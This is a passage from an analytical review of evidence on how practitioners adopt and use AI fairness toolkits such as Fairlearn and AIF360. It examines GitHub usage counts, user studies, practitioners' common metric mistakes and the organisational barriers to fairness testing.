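Function calls that measure unfairness stayed in the code for a median of about 620 days, and calls that reduce it for about 140 days. Cannavale and colleagues report that developers usually added the metrics early and then hardly changed them, a pattern the researchers call "set-and-forget". Developers added mitigation functions one to two years after the matching metrics, and removed two of them within a month.

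The researchers measured each call's lifespan from the commit that added it to the commit that removed it, or to the last commit they analysed if nobody removed it.

These lifespans are hard to reconcile with the projects' own dates. Of the 20 projects, only KServe has at least 620 days between its first and last commits, and 17 have histories shorter than six months. A median of 620 days would therefore have to come largely from KServe, or from lifespans that combine several projects or continue after a project has stopped. The one-to-two-year delay before mitigation is also hard to reconcile with the dates, because it couldn't have happened inside a project that lasted from September to December. The 140-day figure is also based on only a handful of calls in four projects.

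Even an accurate lifespan would be difficult to interpret, because the commit history shows when somebody edited the code but not whether anyone ran it. A fairness metric stays in the code indefinitely whether a student hands in an assignment and never opens it again or a bank runs the same unchanged script every night and reads the results.

### What the code search couldn't find

The study covers only public Python code on GitHub, and only the main branch of each project. This seriously limits what it can show about practitioners at companies. The researchers present it as a study of open-source development, but readers could easily mistake it for a measure of industry use.

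The search also left out Google's What-If Tool, because people mostly use it through its visual interface, which leaves few function calls to find. Google's zero in the table therefore covers only Model Remediation, not the better-known What-If Tool.

The search will also have missed some calls to the toolkits it included. Programmers can rename a function when they load it, for example loading AIF360's AdversarialDebiasing as "AD". The search looked for the full name, so it would miss a later call to "AD". Cannavale and colleagues accepted this to avoid false matches, and describe their count as a lower bound. They didn't check a sample by hand to estimate how many calls they had missed.

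Counts of toolkit use omit teams that write their own fairness checks. An engineer can calculate the approval rate for each group with a line or two of ordinary data-analysis code, and may reasonably prefer that to installing a new library. These counts therefore understate how many people test for fairness.

### Stars and downloads

AIF360's download count suggests much wider use than the number of repositories that depend on it. Ecosyste.ms recorded 21,647 downloads in one month, around September 2025, but only 99 dependent repositories.

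Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a toolkit, because computers also install software automatically. Many teams have a server that sets up and tests a fresh copy of their program every night or after every change, and it may download every library again each time. A single nightly job can produce 30 downloads a month, so about 720 such jobs could account for all 21,647 downloads. Downloads can also undercount users, since a company might download AIF360 once, store it on an internal server and let hundreds of employees install it from there. Without knowing how many downloads were automatic, we can't convert the total into a number of users, and one month's figure can't show whether use is growing.

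AIF360 had 2,641 GitHub stars. It gained 209 in the latest year recorded, compared with an average of roughly 350 a year since 2018. This suggests new interest in AIF360 has slowed, which would fit with how little its developers have updated it. But stars are weak evidence of use, and some people may have moved to Fairlearn.

The number of available toolkits is an even worse guide to how widely they are used, because developers can publish and maintain a toolkit that nobody else uses. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (Mim, 2025) identified 62 fairness repositories on GitHub, of which only 20 were actively maintained.

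### The evidence that adoption has grown

Deng and colleagues reviewed peer-reviewed studies of responsible AI in industry published up to August 2025. They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched several databases, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They included only studies that involved practitioners directly, for example through interviews, surveys or workshops. The GitHub study came out too late for the review, and its method would not have met this requirement.

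On fairness toolkits, the review describes a clear change. Practitioners had limited familiarity with Fairlearn, AIF360 and the What-If Tool before 2022, but since 2023 they have been "actively adopting and adapting these toolkits into their daily operations". Deng and colleagues cite five papers for this, and their descriptions suggest that each observed something slightly different:

- A 2023 paper by Deng and other colleagues is about how companies involve users in auditing AI products. The review cites it as evidence that practitioners use the toolkits in audits.
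- Daniel Schiff, Stephanie Kelley and Javier Camacho Ibáñez (2024) interviewed people about AI ethics auditing. They too reported toolkit use in audits, and found that companies were doing more internal audits, often because of new regulation.
- Lorenn Ruster and Jenny Davis (2025) studied Australian practitioners, some of whom had adapted public responsible-AI resources to their own work.
- Jessie Smith and colleagues (2025) studied practitioners who specialise in AI fairness, many of whom had built dedicated procedures for fairness testing.
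- Gianmario Voria and colleagues (2025) surveyed developers about what they do to make their software fair.

This is good evidence that some companies use the toolkits, because practitioners describe using them in audits, not just knowing about them. But none of the five, as the review describes them, includes counts of toolkit users at two dates. Deng and colleagues infer the growth by comparing earlier papers with later ones, and the later ones include people who are especially likely to use a toolkit, such as auditors and fairness specialists.

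That difference alone could produce apparent growth. Suppose 60% of fairness specialists and 5% of other practitioners use a toolkit, and neither figure changes. A researcher who interviews four specialists and 16 others should expect to meet about three toolkit users, while one who interviews 16 specialists and four others should expect about ten. But the review also finds that companies have created more specialist roles in responsible AI. If so, toolkit use has probably risen with the number of specialists, even if other practitioners' use hasn't changed.

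It's also unclear how much of the new fairness testing uses the toolkits from Microsoft, Google and IBM. Deng and colleagues say that open-source toolkits and companies' in-house tools have spread together. A large company might have started with Fairlearn and then written its own software to suit its data, so engineers who tell an interviewer that they now test for fairness routinely may no longer use Fairlearn.

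The review overstates practitioners' adoption of at least one resource. Citing a 2024 study by Madaio and colleagues, it describes practitioners customising an AI fairness checklist and integrating it into their workflows, and calls this a notable shift from earlier findings. But only three of the study's 13 participants had used the checklist before. This doesn't show that the review is wrong about toolkits, but it is a reason to be careful with its one-line summaries of other studies.

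### What the 161 studies can support

Interviews are the most common method in the literature that Deng and colleagues reviewed. They appear in 106 papers, with an average of 27 participants, while surveys appear in 28 papers and workshops in 26. A sample that small, made up of people who agreed to talk about responsible AI, can't show what share of the profession uses a toolkit.

Just three papers in the review used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people do their normal work, so nearly everything in the review about daily practice depends on what practitioners said they did. This is a bigger problem for measuring use than the scarcity of controlled experiments, because researchers can count users without an experiment. That scarcity would matter more for a claim that toolkits make products fairer.

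The amount of research has also grown. Of the 161 papers, 107 appeared in 2023 or later, so researchers have had many more chances to come across toolkit users.

Most of the evidence comes from Western countries, though the review gives inconsistent figures for the United States. It reports in one place that 130 of the 161 papers, or about 80%, included participants from the United States, and in another that the American share was 38%. Only nine papers included participants from Asia. The findings may therefore not apply well to India or China, where many engineers build AI products.

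Five of the review's nine authors list Microsoft Research as their affiliation, and one of them, Hanna Wallach, co-wrote the 2020 paper that presented Fairlearn. Microsoft has an obvious interest in the finding that practitioners are adopting such tools. Still, the review isn't promotional, since it reports that more than 120 of the papers found that practitioners lacked expertise or training for responsible-AI work, and it warns that people sometimes misuse the tools they have adopted.

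### How both findings could be true

The simplest explanation is that the two groups of researchers looked in different places. A data scientist at an insurance company may run Fairlearn on private code before every release. She would count as a user in an interview study, but Cannavale and colleagues would not find her. Three of the GitHub study's authors, Voria, Gemma Catolino and Fabio Palomba, also worked on the developer survey that the review cites as evidence of adoption.

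Use could also have grown a lot and still be rare. There are no real figures, but suppose 1% of teams used a toolkit in 2021 and 5% did in 2025. Use would have increased fivefold, yet 95% of teams would still not use one. A researcher who interviewed only the teams that did would hear a lot about adoption and could miss how rare it was.

The studies also define use differently. Somebody who computed demographic parity once, two years ago, can truthfully tell an interviewer that her team has used AIF360. Cannavale and colleagues counted only projects that looked like real applications and had a call to a toolkit in their current code or its history. Many practitioners do exploratory work in notebooks they never upload, so a one-off check would come up in an interview but not appear on GitHub.

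Generative AI makes it harder to judge whether toolkit use is growing. Most studies in the review concern older kinds of model, such as those that approve loans or rank job applicants. Deng and colleagues report that people who build chatbots want to test whole conversations, which the standard fairness libraries mostly can't do. More lenders could be using Fairlearn every year while the toolkits' share of all AI projects falls, because so many new projects are chatbots.

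Use of the toolkits has probably grown at large companies that employ people to work on fairness, since practitioners there have described it to several independent groups of researchers. There is much less reason to think that it has spread to small firms or ordinary open-source projects. Measuring the growth would require asking a random sample of practitioners every year or two which toolkit they used, on which product, and when they last ran it.

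## What happens when practitioners work with a toolkit?

People given a fairness toolkit usually compare groups, which many of them wouldn't otherwise have done. They are much worse at choosing what to compare and interpreting the result. Few studies have tested whether the resulting models are fairer, and the most direct of these involved students doing homework.

### Eleven newcomers and a tutoring model

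In a think-aloud study by Deng and colleagues, eleven newcomers to Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) tried one of the toolkits on a tutoring model. They wanted to get started quickly, so they used the documentation partly as a crash course in fairness and looked for examples they could adapt to their task and code that would work with their existing model. Learning a fairness toolkit this way can hide mistakes, because a metric copied from a lending tutorial into a tutoring project will run and return a number even if it doesn't suit the project. The approach is more sensible for most libraries, where mistakes tend to show up as an error message or an obviously wrong chart.

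Participants had more trouble with the parts that weren't programming. Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) discuss this study and two others in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* and conclude that toolkits give practitioners too little support in designing the right evaluation. Deng's participants recognised they didn't know enough about the subject and wanted help from specialists, presumably teachers in this case. A toolkit's documentation could include guidance on when to seek that help.

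According to Balayn and colleagues, practitioners in these studies also often changed their task inappropriately to suit the tool. Suppose a model predicts each pupil's exam mark from 0 to 100. Most fairness metrics are designed for yes-or-no decisions, so a team might convert the marks into "below 50" and "50 or above". If the model predicts 8 marks too many for every girl, but few girls have marks near 50, the converted version will show almost no difference between girls and boys. The error will still matter if the school uses the predicted marks to decide how many hours of tutoring each pupil gets.

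Another mistake was to delete the column that recorded pupils' sex and assume that this had solved the problem.

### Why deleting the column doesn't work

Other columns can carry much of the same information. In a hypothetical school, 100 girls and 100 boys need help equally often. In the past, teachers offered tutoring to 30% of the boys and only 10% of the girls, perhaps because the struggling boys made more noise. A model trained on these records will tend to reproduce the 20-percentage-point gap.

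Now the team deletes the sex column. The data still shows which pupils take woodwork and which take textiles, and 90% of the boys take woodwork while 90% of the girls take textiles. The past rates of tutoring in each subject were therefore:

woodwork: (0.9 × 30%) + (0.1 × 10%) = 28%

textiles: (0.1 × 30%) + (0.9 × 10%) = 12%

If the model offers tutoring at those rates, the results by sex are:

boys: (0.9 × 28%) + (0.1 × 12%) = 26.4%

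girls: (0.1 × 28%) + (0.9 × 12%) = 13.6%

The gap is still 12.8 points, nearly two-thirds of what it was. With a few more columns like this one, such as sports clubs, the model could predict most pupils' sex, and the gap would return to almost 20 points.

Deleting the sex column from the data also makes the gap between girls and boys harder to find, because nobody can compare the two groups. A team can instead leave sex out of the model's inputs and keep it for testing, as Fairlearn's measurement tool allows.

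Data scientists call a column like woodwork a proxy. One participant in Balayn and colleagues' study said they only realised that "just protecting some variables" doesn't completely remove the bias after the interviewer mentioned proxies.

### Thirty practitioners and two hospital tasks

To find out whether toolkits change how people work, Balayn and colleagues compared newcomers before and after an introduction to a toolkit, and compared newcomers with experienced users. They interviewed 30 practitioners between April and June 2022. Ten had no practical experience of measuring fairness, eleven had used Fairlearn and nine had used AIF360.

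All the participants planned a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The ten newcomers then took a tutorial on one of the toolkits and did a second task, predicting which people would use a lot of medical services. Participants talked through what they would do, and the researchers supplied ready-made code when someone wanted to explore the data. The study is therefore better evidence of how people reason about fairness than of how well they program.

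On the first task, the newcomers didn't readily consider fairness. After the tutorial, they began to discuss whether the model's outputs might be unfair, how to reduce the problem, and how much accuracy they would lose by doing so. This is good evidence that an introduction to a toolkit can get people to start thinking about fairness.

It's less clear how much the toolkit itself helped. The newcomers had also spent up to two hours with someone who kept asking about harms, and the researchers report that the newcomers mentioned the benefits of this discussion more than the toolkit's. The study didn't include a group that had the discussion without the tutorial, which would have separated the two effects.

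The researchers also looked for participants who took the toolkit at face value. They ran every available metric without considering what each one meant, and called the model satisfactory when certain values, often chosen arbitrarily, looked good enough.

| Experience with fairness | Participants | Took the toolkit at face value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 |
| Some | 9 | 4 |
| A lot | 11 | 2 |

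Experience probably helps, but the groups are small. If experience made no difference, chance would produce a gap this wide between the top and bottom rows, in the same direction, about one time in sixteen.

How participants had learned about fairness seems to matter at least as much as how long they had worked on it. All ten participants who had discussed fairness with researchers or with colleagues from other disciplines chose metrics to suit the task. Half of those who had learned about the metrics mainly through the code looked at every metric without reflecting on what it meant. Four participants had taken ethics courses that introduced toolkits but didn't raise any harms in the interview. People who seek out discussions about fairness may be more thoughtful to begin with, so these comparisons can't show that the discussions caused the difference.

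General experience with machine learning helped too. Three participants who had no experience with fairness and didn't know the concept of equalized odds still evaluated the model separately for different groups of patients. Some participants with a little fairness training but less technical experience did not.

The choice between Fairlearn and AIF360 made no noticeable difference to how participants thought about harm. This suggests that a better-designed library would help only to a limited extent.

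The researchers recruited partly through the toolkits' chat channels and didn't pay participants, who were therefore probably more interested in fairness than most practitioners. Even in this group, 12 of the 30 accepted the numbers without questioning them.

### When every metric is on the screen

Running all the metrics sounds thorough, and it would be if someone then decided which ones mattered. The danger is in choosing afterwards. Take the bank's loan model from earlier, and suppose that the bank tolerates gaps of up to 5 percentage points:

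| What the bank compares | Group A | Group B | Within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 88% | 86% | Yes |
| Approved applicants who would default | 10% | 7% | Yes |
| Good applicants whom the model approves | 90% | 70% | No |
| All applicants whom the model approves | 60% | 30% | No |

A team that sees these results before choosing its metric can truthfully report that the model passed. This can happen without dishonesty, because to a data scientist who doesn't know why the rows differ, the first two look as good a choice as the last two.

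The records can also mislead, as in Microsoft's invented hospital. In the first hospital task, a patient who needed to return but couldn't afford to looks the same in the records as one who recovered, and no comparison of the model's errors would reveal the difference.

Another question is whether the hospital should use such a model to save money at all. Balayn and colleagues found no evidence that toolkits made participants think more, or less, about harms beyond the distribution of the model's outputs, such as offensive categories in the data and poor working conditions for the people who label it. A toolkit could still plausibly make people forget such harms. The study did find that many participants thought too little about the metrics themselves.

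Of the 20 participants who already had experience with fairness, 55% were worried about the toolkits. One said, "Fairness for many companies is just a small checkbox." Another expected people to quote fairness metrics without knowing their definitions, as they already do with precision and recall, two standard measures of accuracy. A third thought the toolkits' greatest benefit was that their many options made people realise how difficult fairness is. The last two may both be right, since a list of 71 metrics could lead some people to think carefully about fairness and others to compute every metric without thinking.

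### Deciding on the basis of a colleague's analysis

The person who runs a toolkit often isn't the person who decides what to do about the results. In *Towards Fairness in Practice*, Richardson, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2021) asked 20 practitioners to act as their team's decision-maker in a simulation. They gave participants a notebook of code and results that a teammate had supposedly prepared. One of the tools was Aequitas, a fairness toolkit that doesn't come from Microsoft, Google or IBM.

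The toolkits very strongly influenced participants' decisions, but participants also had many criticisms of how the tools presented results. This is a concern because people can act on a chart they have misread. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) reports that the 2021 paper also discusses the danger that an easy tool will encourage people to trust it too much.

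The experiment probably overstates how much a toolkit would influence a real launch. Berman and colleagues point out that participants read a notebook instead of talking with a team, and made the decision alone. They had no sales director pressing them to meet a deadline, and they couldn't ask the imaginary teammate where the data came from. Real decision-makers may also spend less time on the results than study participants do.

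### Are the resulting models fairer?

In *Fairkit, fairkit, on the wall, who's the fairest of them all?*, Johnson, Bartola and colleagues (2023) had 54 software-engineering students train models with three tools, then measured the models. The tools were AIF360; scikit-learn, a standard machine-learning library without fairness metrics; and fairkit-learn, the researchers' own toolkit.

Fairkit-learn trains a large number of models with different methods and settings, then measures the accuracy and fairness of each. It displays only those where a gain on one measure would mean a loss on another. In an example with data on criminal reoffending, the tool trained about 80 models and displayed seven. The user could raise the disparate impact ratio from 45% to 69% by accepting a drop in accuracy from 68% to 63%. A data scientist could work this out with AIF360, but she would have to write the search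 and chart the results herself.

Each student used all three tools, with a different dataset for each, and the researchers varied the order. With each tool, the student had to find the most accurate model, the fairest model, and the best balance between accuracy and fairness.

When students looked for the fairest model, they generally found slightly fairer ones with AIF360 than with fairkit-learn, and both tools did better than scikit-learn. When they tried to balance fairness with accuracy, fairkit-learn generally gave the fairest models, with almost no loss of accuracy. The toolkits therefore helped in this experiment, at least for students who had been told to look for a fair model.

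Without a toolkit, 25 students used some metric to find the fairest model in scikit-learn, and 21 of them used accuracy or something close to it. Eight chose a model because its accuracy was the highest, while three thought that lower accuracy made a model more likely to be fair. Fifteen students made what they called an educated guess, and two of them favoured the model that had reached the highest accuracy in the shortest time. Seven students wrote their own metric for the homework, so a toolkit isn't strictly necessary, but most students didn't write one.

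Johnson and colleagues have an interest in the result because they built Fairkit-learn, the tool that came out ahead on their main measure. They also report that AIF360 did better when fairness was the only goal, and that even well-informed students sometimes failed to choose the fairest model. Fairkit-learn uses the metrics and algorithms from IBM's AIF360, so IBM's work contributed to its success, and the comparison mostly tests the effect of adding a search and a chart.

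The headline result, that models were up to 67% fairer and 10% more accurate than those people are likely to train with scikit-learn, warrants more caution. For part of their analysis, the researchers compared the models students chose using fairkit-learn with scikit-learn models on default settings. The students had picked from many candidates, while nobody had tried to improve the default models. Accuracy also rose by 4 to 7 points in this comparison, which suggests that some of the benefit came from a more thorough search and had nothing to do with fairness.

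"Fairer" here means a better score on a fairness metric. The students could see these metrics while choosing, so the experiment tested whether they could improve a number the tool showed them. It did not test whether any group of people would have been better off, and no borrower or defendant depended on the students' models.

Only one student had worked as a data scientist. The researchers cite evidence that students behave much like professionals in programming studies, which is reasonable for writing code but less convincing for deciding how much accuracy an employer should give up. The experiment also dates from 2020 or earlier, since an earlier version of the paper, *Fairkit, Fairkit, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?* (Johnson, Bartola and colleagues, 2020), appeared that December. Fairlearn was then only a mitigation algorithm with no visual display, and the researchers left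 it out.

### Easy to use, or effective?

Most tests of responsible-AI tools don't examine the resulting product. Berman and colleagues analysed 37 publications about 27 such tools, including Fairlearn, AIF360, the What-If Tool and model cards. They distinguish usability (how easily people can use a tool) from effectiveness (whether using it causes the intended improvement). Only four of the publications directly discussed effectiveness, and all four were about workshops, teaching materials or guides for community groups, not code libraries.

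The researchers chose the 27 tools for variety, so four in 37 isn't an estimate for the whole field. They searched only public documents, in late 2022, and Microsoft or Google may well have run better tests internally. Two of the three researchers worked at Google Research, which makes some of these tools and has little to gain from a finding that hardly anyone has tested whether they work.

Usability and effectiveness can conflict. One of the 37 publications examined AIF360 and the What-If Tool, and compared an automated approach with an interactive one. Automation made people more efficient, but the paper warned that users might understand less because they explored less. A team that judged the two approaches only by speed would choose the automated one and overlook this risk.

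For a better test, Berman and colleagues suggest that a tool's makers first write down how it is supposed to work, as a chain of causes. For Fairlearn and the British dictation software, the chain might be:

1. The team runs Fairlearn and sees that the software makes more mistakes for Scottish speakers.
2. The team considers the gap serious enough to act on.
3. It records more Scottish speakers and retrains the model.
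4. Scottish customers get more accurate transcripts.

Researchers can test each link separately. The think-aloud study and the hospital interviews mostly concern the first link, and the simulated decision concerns the second. Johnson and colleagues went straight to something like the third, with students who had no team to persuade. None of these studies tested the fourth, which is the one that matters to the customers.

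A convincing test of the whole chain would be difficult. In a laboratory, researchers can randomly assign people to work with or without a toolkit, but the setting is artificial. Following real teams for a year is more realistic, but many other things could explain the results, such as a new manager who cares about fairness. The toolkit itself may also change halfway through. Berman and colleagues add that the field hasn't agreed on how to measure success or what a suitable comparison group would look like.

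### Remedies, and which of them anyone has tested

Researchers have proposed a remedy for nearly every mistake in these studies, and have tested very few of them.

One exception is *JupyterLab in Retrograde* (2024), an experiment that tested notifications that appear while people work. Its software follows a data scientist's code and notifies her when, for example, she uses a protected characteristic or a possible proxy for one. Fifty-one data scientists built loan models with notifications throughout, only at the end, or not at all. The notifications led people to avoid using protected characteristics as inputs, deal with missing data, and reduce differences in model performance between demographic groups. This design is stronger than a before-and-after interview because it has a comparison group, though the three conditions averaged only 17 people each.

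This result is also more encouraging than what Balayn and colleagues found with Fairlearn, whose warnings practitioners don't always seem to heed. The difference is probably that Fairlearn's developers put general warnings in the documentation, which people skim, while the experimental software showed comments on the user's own data while she was using it.

| What went wrong | Proposed remedy | Has anyone tested it? |
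|---|---|---|
| Deleting a column and forgetting about proxies | Warnings about the user's own data as she works | Yes, with 51 data scientists in the 2024 experiment |
| Running every metric without considering its meaning | Pop-up warnings, attention checks or training before people use the toolkit, as Balayn and colleagues suggest | Not in this form |
| Changing the task to suit the tool | Support for more kinds of model, and guidance from the start of a project | No known test |
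| Trusting results that the tool presents poorly | A rubric for toolkit designers, from Richardson and colleagues | They based it on practitioners' feedback, but there is no known test of a toolkit redesigned to meet it |
| Using accuracy as a stand-in for fairness | A chart of the best available trade-offs, as in fairkit-learn | Yes, with 54 students, by the people who made it |
| Thinking only about what the toolkit measures | Courses with realistic cases, and discussion with affected people and specialists | Only indirectly, from differences between people who had and hadn't learned this way |

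Both tested remedies are software, probably because software is the easiest to test. A researcher can switch off notifications for a third of the participants, but has to wait two years to find out whether a course has changed how people work by then.

Balayn and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners could also come to click through pop-ups and attention checks without thinking. In their interviews, participants who had been running metrics without much thought reflected on their choices once an interviewer asked what a particular metric would mean for a particular use. A simpler approach could be for a colleague to ask the same question in a short review before the team looks at any results. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving every participant the same toolkit and having a colleague question only half of them.

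## Why do some teams use these resources and others not?

Teams that don't use these resources mostly give practical reasons. They lack the demographic data a fairness toolkit needs, they build products its metrics don't suit, or nobody on the team has the time and authority to do the work. But these are practitioners' own accounts, and a survey of 181 people in the software industry contradicts them on how much an employer's support matters.

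### Tools that don't fit the product

Many product teams have little use for a toolkit's mitigation algorithms because they try to fix fairness problems by changing the training data. *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), written as IBM and Microsoft were releasing their first fairness toolkits, draws on interviews with 35 practitioners from 25 teams at ten large companies and a survey with 267 usable responses. Academic work at the time concentrated on correcting the model and treated the training data as fixed, but most of the interviewees' teams looked to the data first. Among survey respondents whose teams had tried to solve a fairness problem, 73% had collected more training data, the most common remedy. A toolkit can still show such a team which group its product serves badly.

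Several interviewees' teams had searched the research literature for a fairness metric but often found none that readily suited their product. Most published metrics dealt with allocation harms, while teams working on web search, chatbots and image captions often worried about stereotypes.

In *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2021) watched teams try to choose a metric. They recruited 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. Seven of the teams completed two 90-minute workshops to plan how to compare their product's performance between groups. Some teams had a standard measure, such as the share of words a speech recogniser gets wrong, and chose fairly easily, but most didn't. A team working on text prediction normally counted how often users accepted its suggestions, but one member objected that "usage is not a success metric". A slow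 typist might accept a mediocre suggestion that a fast typist would ignore, so two groups could have the same acceptance rate even if one got worse suggestions.

On a team working on fraud detection, the fraud specialists wanted the model to be as strict as possible, while the business side didn't want it to flag nearly every client. The team gave in to the business side, and its technical manager said that the customer defines the best metric. The customer was the company running the payment platform. The people whose payments the model might wrongly block took no part in the discussion. A toolkit can compute missed fraud and wrongly blocked payments for every group, but people still have to decide whose losses matter more.

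Fairness testing has also been patchy in fields that suit the toolkits well, so poor fit can't be the whole explanation. In their 2026 review, Deng and colleagues describe a few studies of finance, human resources and healthcare, where models often make the yes-or-no decisions that most fairness metrics assume. Companies in these fields often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned it to anyone with the expertise to do it.

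### Data that teams don't have

Many of Holstein's interviewees could get demographic information only for whole regions or organisations, if at all, so they couldn't sort individual users into groups. Companies that sell software to American schools, for example, typically can't collect pupils' gender or race because of district policies and a federal law on education records. Of the survey respondents who answered the question, 70% said tools for testing fairness without demographic data on individuals would be very or extremely useful.

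Group-level data can reveal something. Suppose a reading app listens to pupils read aloud. It recognises 88% of words at a school where 20% of pupils speak English as a second language, and 80% of words at a school where 60% do. Call its accuracy *a* for first-language speakers and *b* for second-language speakers. If each group gets the same accuracy at both schools, then

0.8*a* + 0.2*b* = 88

0.4*a* + 0.6*b* = 80

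The solution is *a* = 92 and *b* = 72, a gap of 20 points. But if the second school just has worse microphones, the real gap could be zero. One interviewee pointed out that sometimes only a school's gifted or remedial pupils use the product, so figures for the whole school don't describe the users. A few teams had tried to work with data like this, but all soon gave up for lack of time and resources.

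Other teams tried guessing people's demographics. One, working on automated hiring, built a tool that estimated sex and ethnicity from names and internet addresses, then decided not to use it. Wrong guesses can make a gap between groups look smaller than it is. If a tool mislabels one person in five in each of two equally large groups, a real gap of 10 points will look like 6, because a fifth of the people in each measured group belong to the other one.

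In workshops that Madaio and colleagues ran, participants described a conflict between testing for fairness and their employers' privacy requirements. One didn't think their company had an approved way to collect the data needed for the tests. Several teams considered asking colleagues to volunteer their own details. This would be quick, but the test set would contain only "people who type like us", as one participant put it.

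However, teams lack demographic data partly because collecting it costs money. To test a speech recogniser, a company could pay a few hundred people to record themselves and state their background, without needing to know every customer's ethnicity. One participant raised the idea of paying for a focus group. Some companies face legal or contractual barriers, but others have not decided that the data is worth buying.

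### Time, reward and authority

Madaio and colleagues left two to six weeks between each team's workshops and encouraged participants to keep planning between them. None of the teams met to discuss their plans, though some mentioned other fairness work. These people had volunteered for the study and already had the start of a plan, so ignorance and a badly designed tool seem unlikely explanations. A product manager described being told to launch in many languages and places at once, and said there was tension over anything that slowed this down.

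Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, give the most detail on how employers treat responsible-AI work. In late 2019 they interviewed 26 people in 19 organisations whose work touched on responsible AI. Eleven did this work as volunteers, outside their official role. Employers most often judged interviewees on work that brought in revenue, and interviewees in product teams often had to express their results in clicks, new users or customers lost. A fairness test that stops a bad launch improves none of these numbers. One interviewee said many volunteers had trouble fitting the work into their performance evaluations.

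Even people who found the time couldn't always act on what they learned. A data scientist who volunteered with a responsible-AI team had seen ethical concerns but said that "more senior people are making the decisions". Others thought their employers listened to them because of their own seniority. The researchers later held a workshop at a machine-learning conference, where several groups recommended that people at many levels of a company, from ordinary employees to board members, be able to veto an AI system.

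Teams that say they had no time for fairness work may also be saying politely that it wasn't a priority. According to Holstein and colleagues, teams often looked for security risks before anything went wrong but investigated fairness mainly after a customer complained, so the same engineers evidently found time for security under the same deadlines. In the survey, 21% of respondents said their team prioritised fairness a lot or a great deal, and 36% said not at all.

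This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is incomplete. Rakova and colleagues spoke only to people who already worked on responsible AI, so they learned what hinders those people but not why others never start. They also didn't compare similar teams with and without support, and people tend to blame their employer before themselves. The explanation also doesn't easily account for the eleven volunteers, who did the work without official time for it.

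Conditions have improved in some companies since 2019. Deng and colleagues cite several recent studies in which good documentation counts towards some practitioners' performance targets. These practitioners kept documenting even though it was laborious, as one would expect if rewards matter. Start-ups struggle more than large companies because they are trying to survive and seldom have a separate team for this work.

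### What training can and can't fix

Lack of knowledge is an obvious explanation for why people misuse toolkits, and it probably keeps some from using them at all. Mim notes that practitioners in Lee and Singh's 2021 study found the toolkits hard to learn. Deng and colleagues cite interview studies from 2021 to 2025 in which practitioners who wanted to use a toolkit didn't understand the difference between fairness measures such as disparate impact and equal opportunity. In several surveys, practitioners named lack of knowledge and training as their biggest obstacle to responsible-AI work.

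Better courses would help with that, but some teams also lack knowledge that courses don't teach. A developer told Holstein and colleagues about an image-captioning system that kept misidentifying major celebrities from certain countries. The obvious remedy was to add more pictures of them. But nobody on the team knew what the Taiwanese celebrities, for instance, looked like, so they needed a colleague from Taiwan to check the new pictures.

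Training also can't settle disagreements like the fraud-detection team's about what fairness should mean for a particular product. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), based on interviews with 26 practitioners across 23 countries, concludes that teams need to agree on definitions and metrics with the people who have a stake in the product.

### A survey that contradicts the interviews

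Voria, Lambiase and colleagues (2024), in *From Expectation to Habit*, tested several explanations at once. They surveyed 181 people in the software industry using UTAUT2, a standard model of why people take up a technology. Respondents rated statements on a seven-point scale, covering matters such as how useful and easy they expected fairness toolkits to be, and answered one question about how often they used them. The researchers then estimated how well each factor predicted intention to use a toolkit and reported use, with the other factors held constant:

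| Factor | Effect on intention to use | Effect on reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usefulness | 0.465 | Only indirect, through intention |
| Habit | 0.323 | 0.543 |
| Intention | – | 0.161 |
| Organisational and technical support | 0.090 (not significant) | 0.091 (not significant) |
| Expected ease of use | 0.056 (not significant) | Not tested |
| Other people's opinions | 0.011 (not significant) | Not tested |
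| Enjoyment | −0.067 (not significant) | Not tested |

The effects are in standard deviations. Other things being equal, a respondent whose expectation of usefulness was one standard deviation above average would have an intention 0.465 standard deviations above average. The 0.543 for habit is probably a misprint, because the test statistic and standard deviation printed beside it imply about 0.45. Even at 0.45, habit would be the strongest predictor of use by a wide margin.

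Voria and colleagues conclude that practitioners adopt toolkits largely on their own initiative and don't treat organisational support as a critical factor. Rakova's interviewees gave a different account of organisational support, but the two studies conflict less than they appear to, for several reasons.

The effect of support on use was not statistically significant, meaning that the data can't rule out an effect of zero, but this doesn't show that the effect is zero. The standard deviation printed for the effect is 0.054, so the plausible range runs from just below zero to about 0.2. That range includes 0.161, the estimate for intention, which the researchers count as a driver of adoption.

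Controlling for habit may also hide the effect of support. If a company sets aside an afternoon before each release for running Fairlearn, after a year its data scientists might do this without thinking and score highly on habit. Compared with people elsewhere who have equally strong habits, the company's support would then seem to add nothing, even though it created the habit. The link between habit and use is also nearly circular, since people who say that using a toolkit has become a habit will report using it often.

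The researchers recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and gave priority to those who were highly familiar with fairness and fairness toolkits at work. That excludes most people whose employers never gave them a reason to open a toolkit. If support mainly affects whether people start using toolkits, a sample of those who have already started can't show that effect. Only 14% of respondents were data analysts, data engineers or data scientists, the people most likely to run a toolkit.

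The survey's measure of support was also narrower than the interviewees' complaints. In the standard version of the model, the questions on support ask whether people have the necessary resources and knowledge and can get help. Someone could answer yes to all of them and still have no power to delay a launch. Voria and colleagues asked whether respondents' employers required them to use a toolkit, but left the answer out of the model. They measured use with a single self-reported frequency, which they did not check against any code.

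The survey is more persuasive on usefulness. People who expect a toolkit to work are more likely to say they'll use it, and once they expect that, ease of use matters much less. This suggests that companies could win more users by publishing examples of toolkits improving products than by improving the interface. The researchers also advise managers to build toolkits into daily work so that employees form a habit, which is sensible but amounts to organisational support.

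At least one later paper, by Deng and colleagues, reports nearly the opposite of what the survey found. It cites Voria and colleagues, almost certainly for this survey, as finding that fairness testing has become "habitual" for some developers, especially where employers support learning and adopting the toolkits. The claim about habit is a fair summary. The claim about employer support may well be true of the industry, but neither effect of support was statistically significant in the survey.

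### Toolkits for people without power

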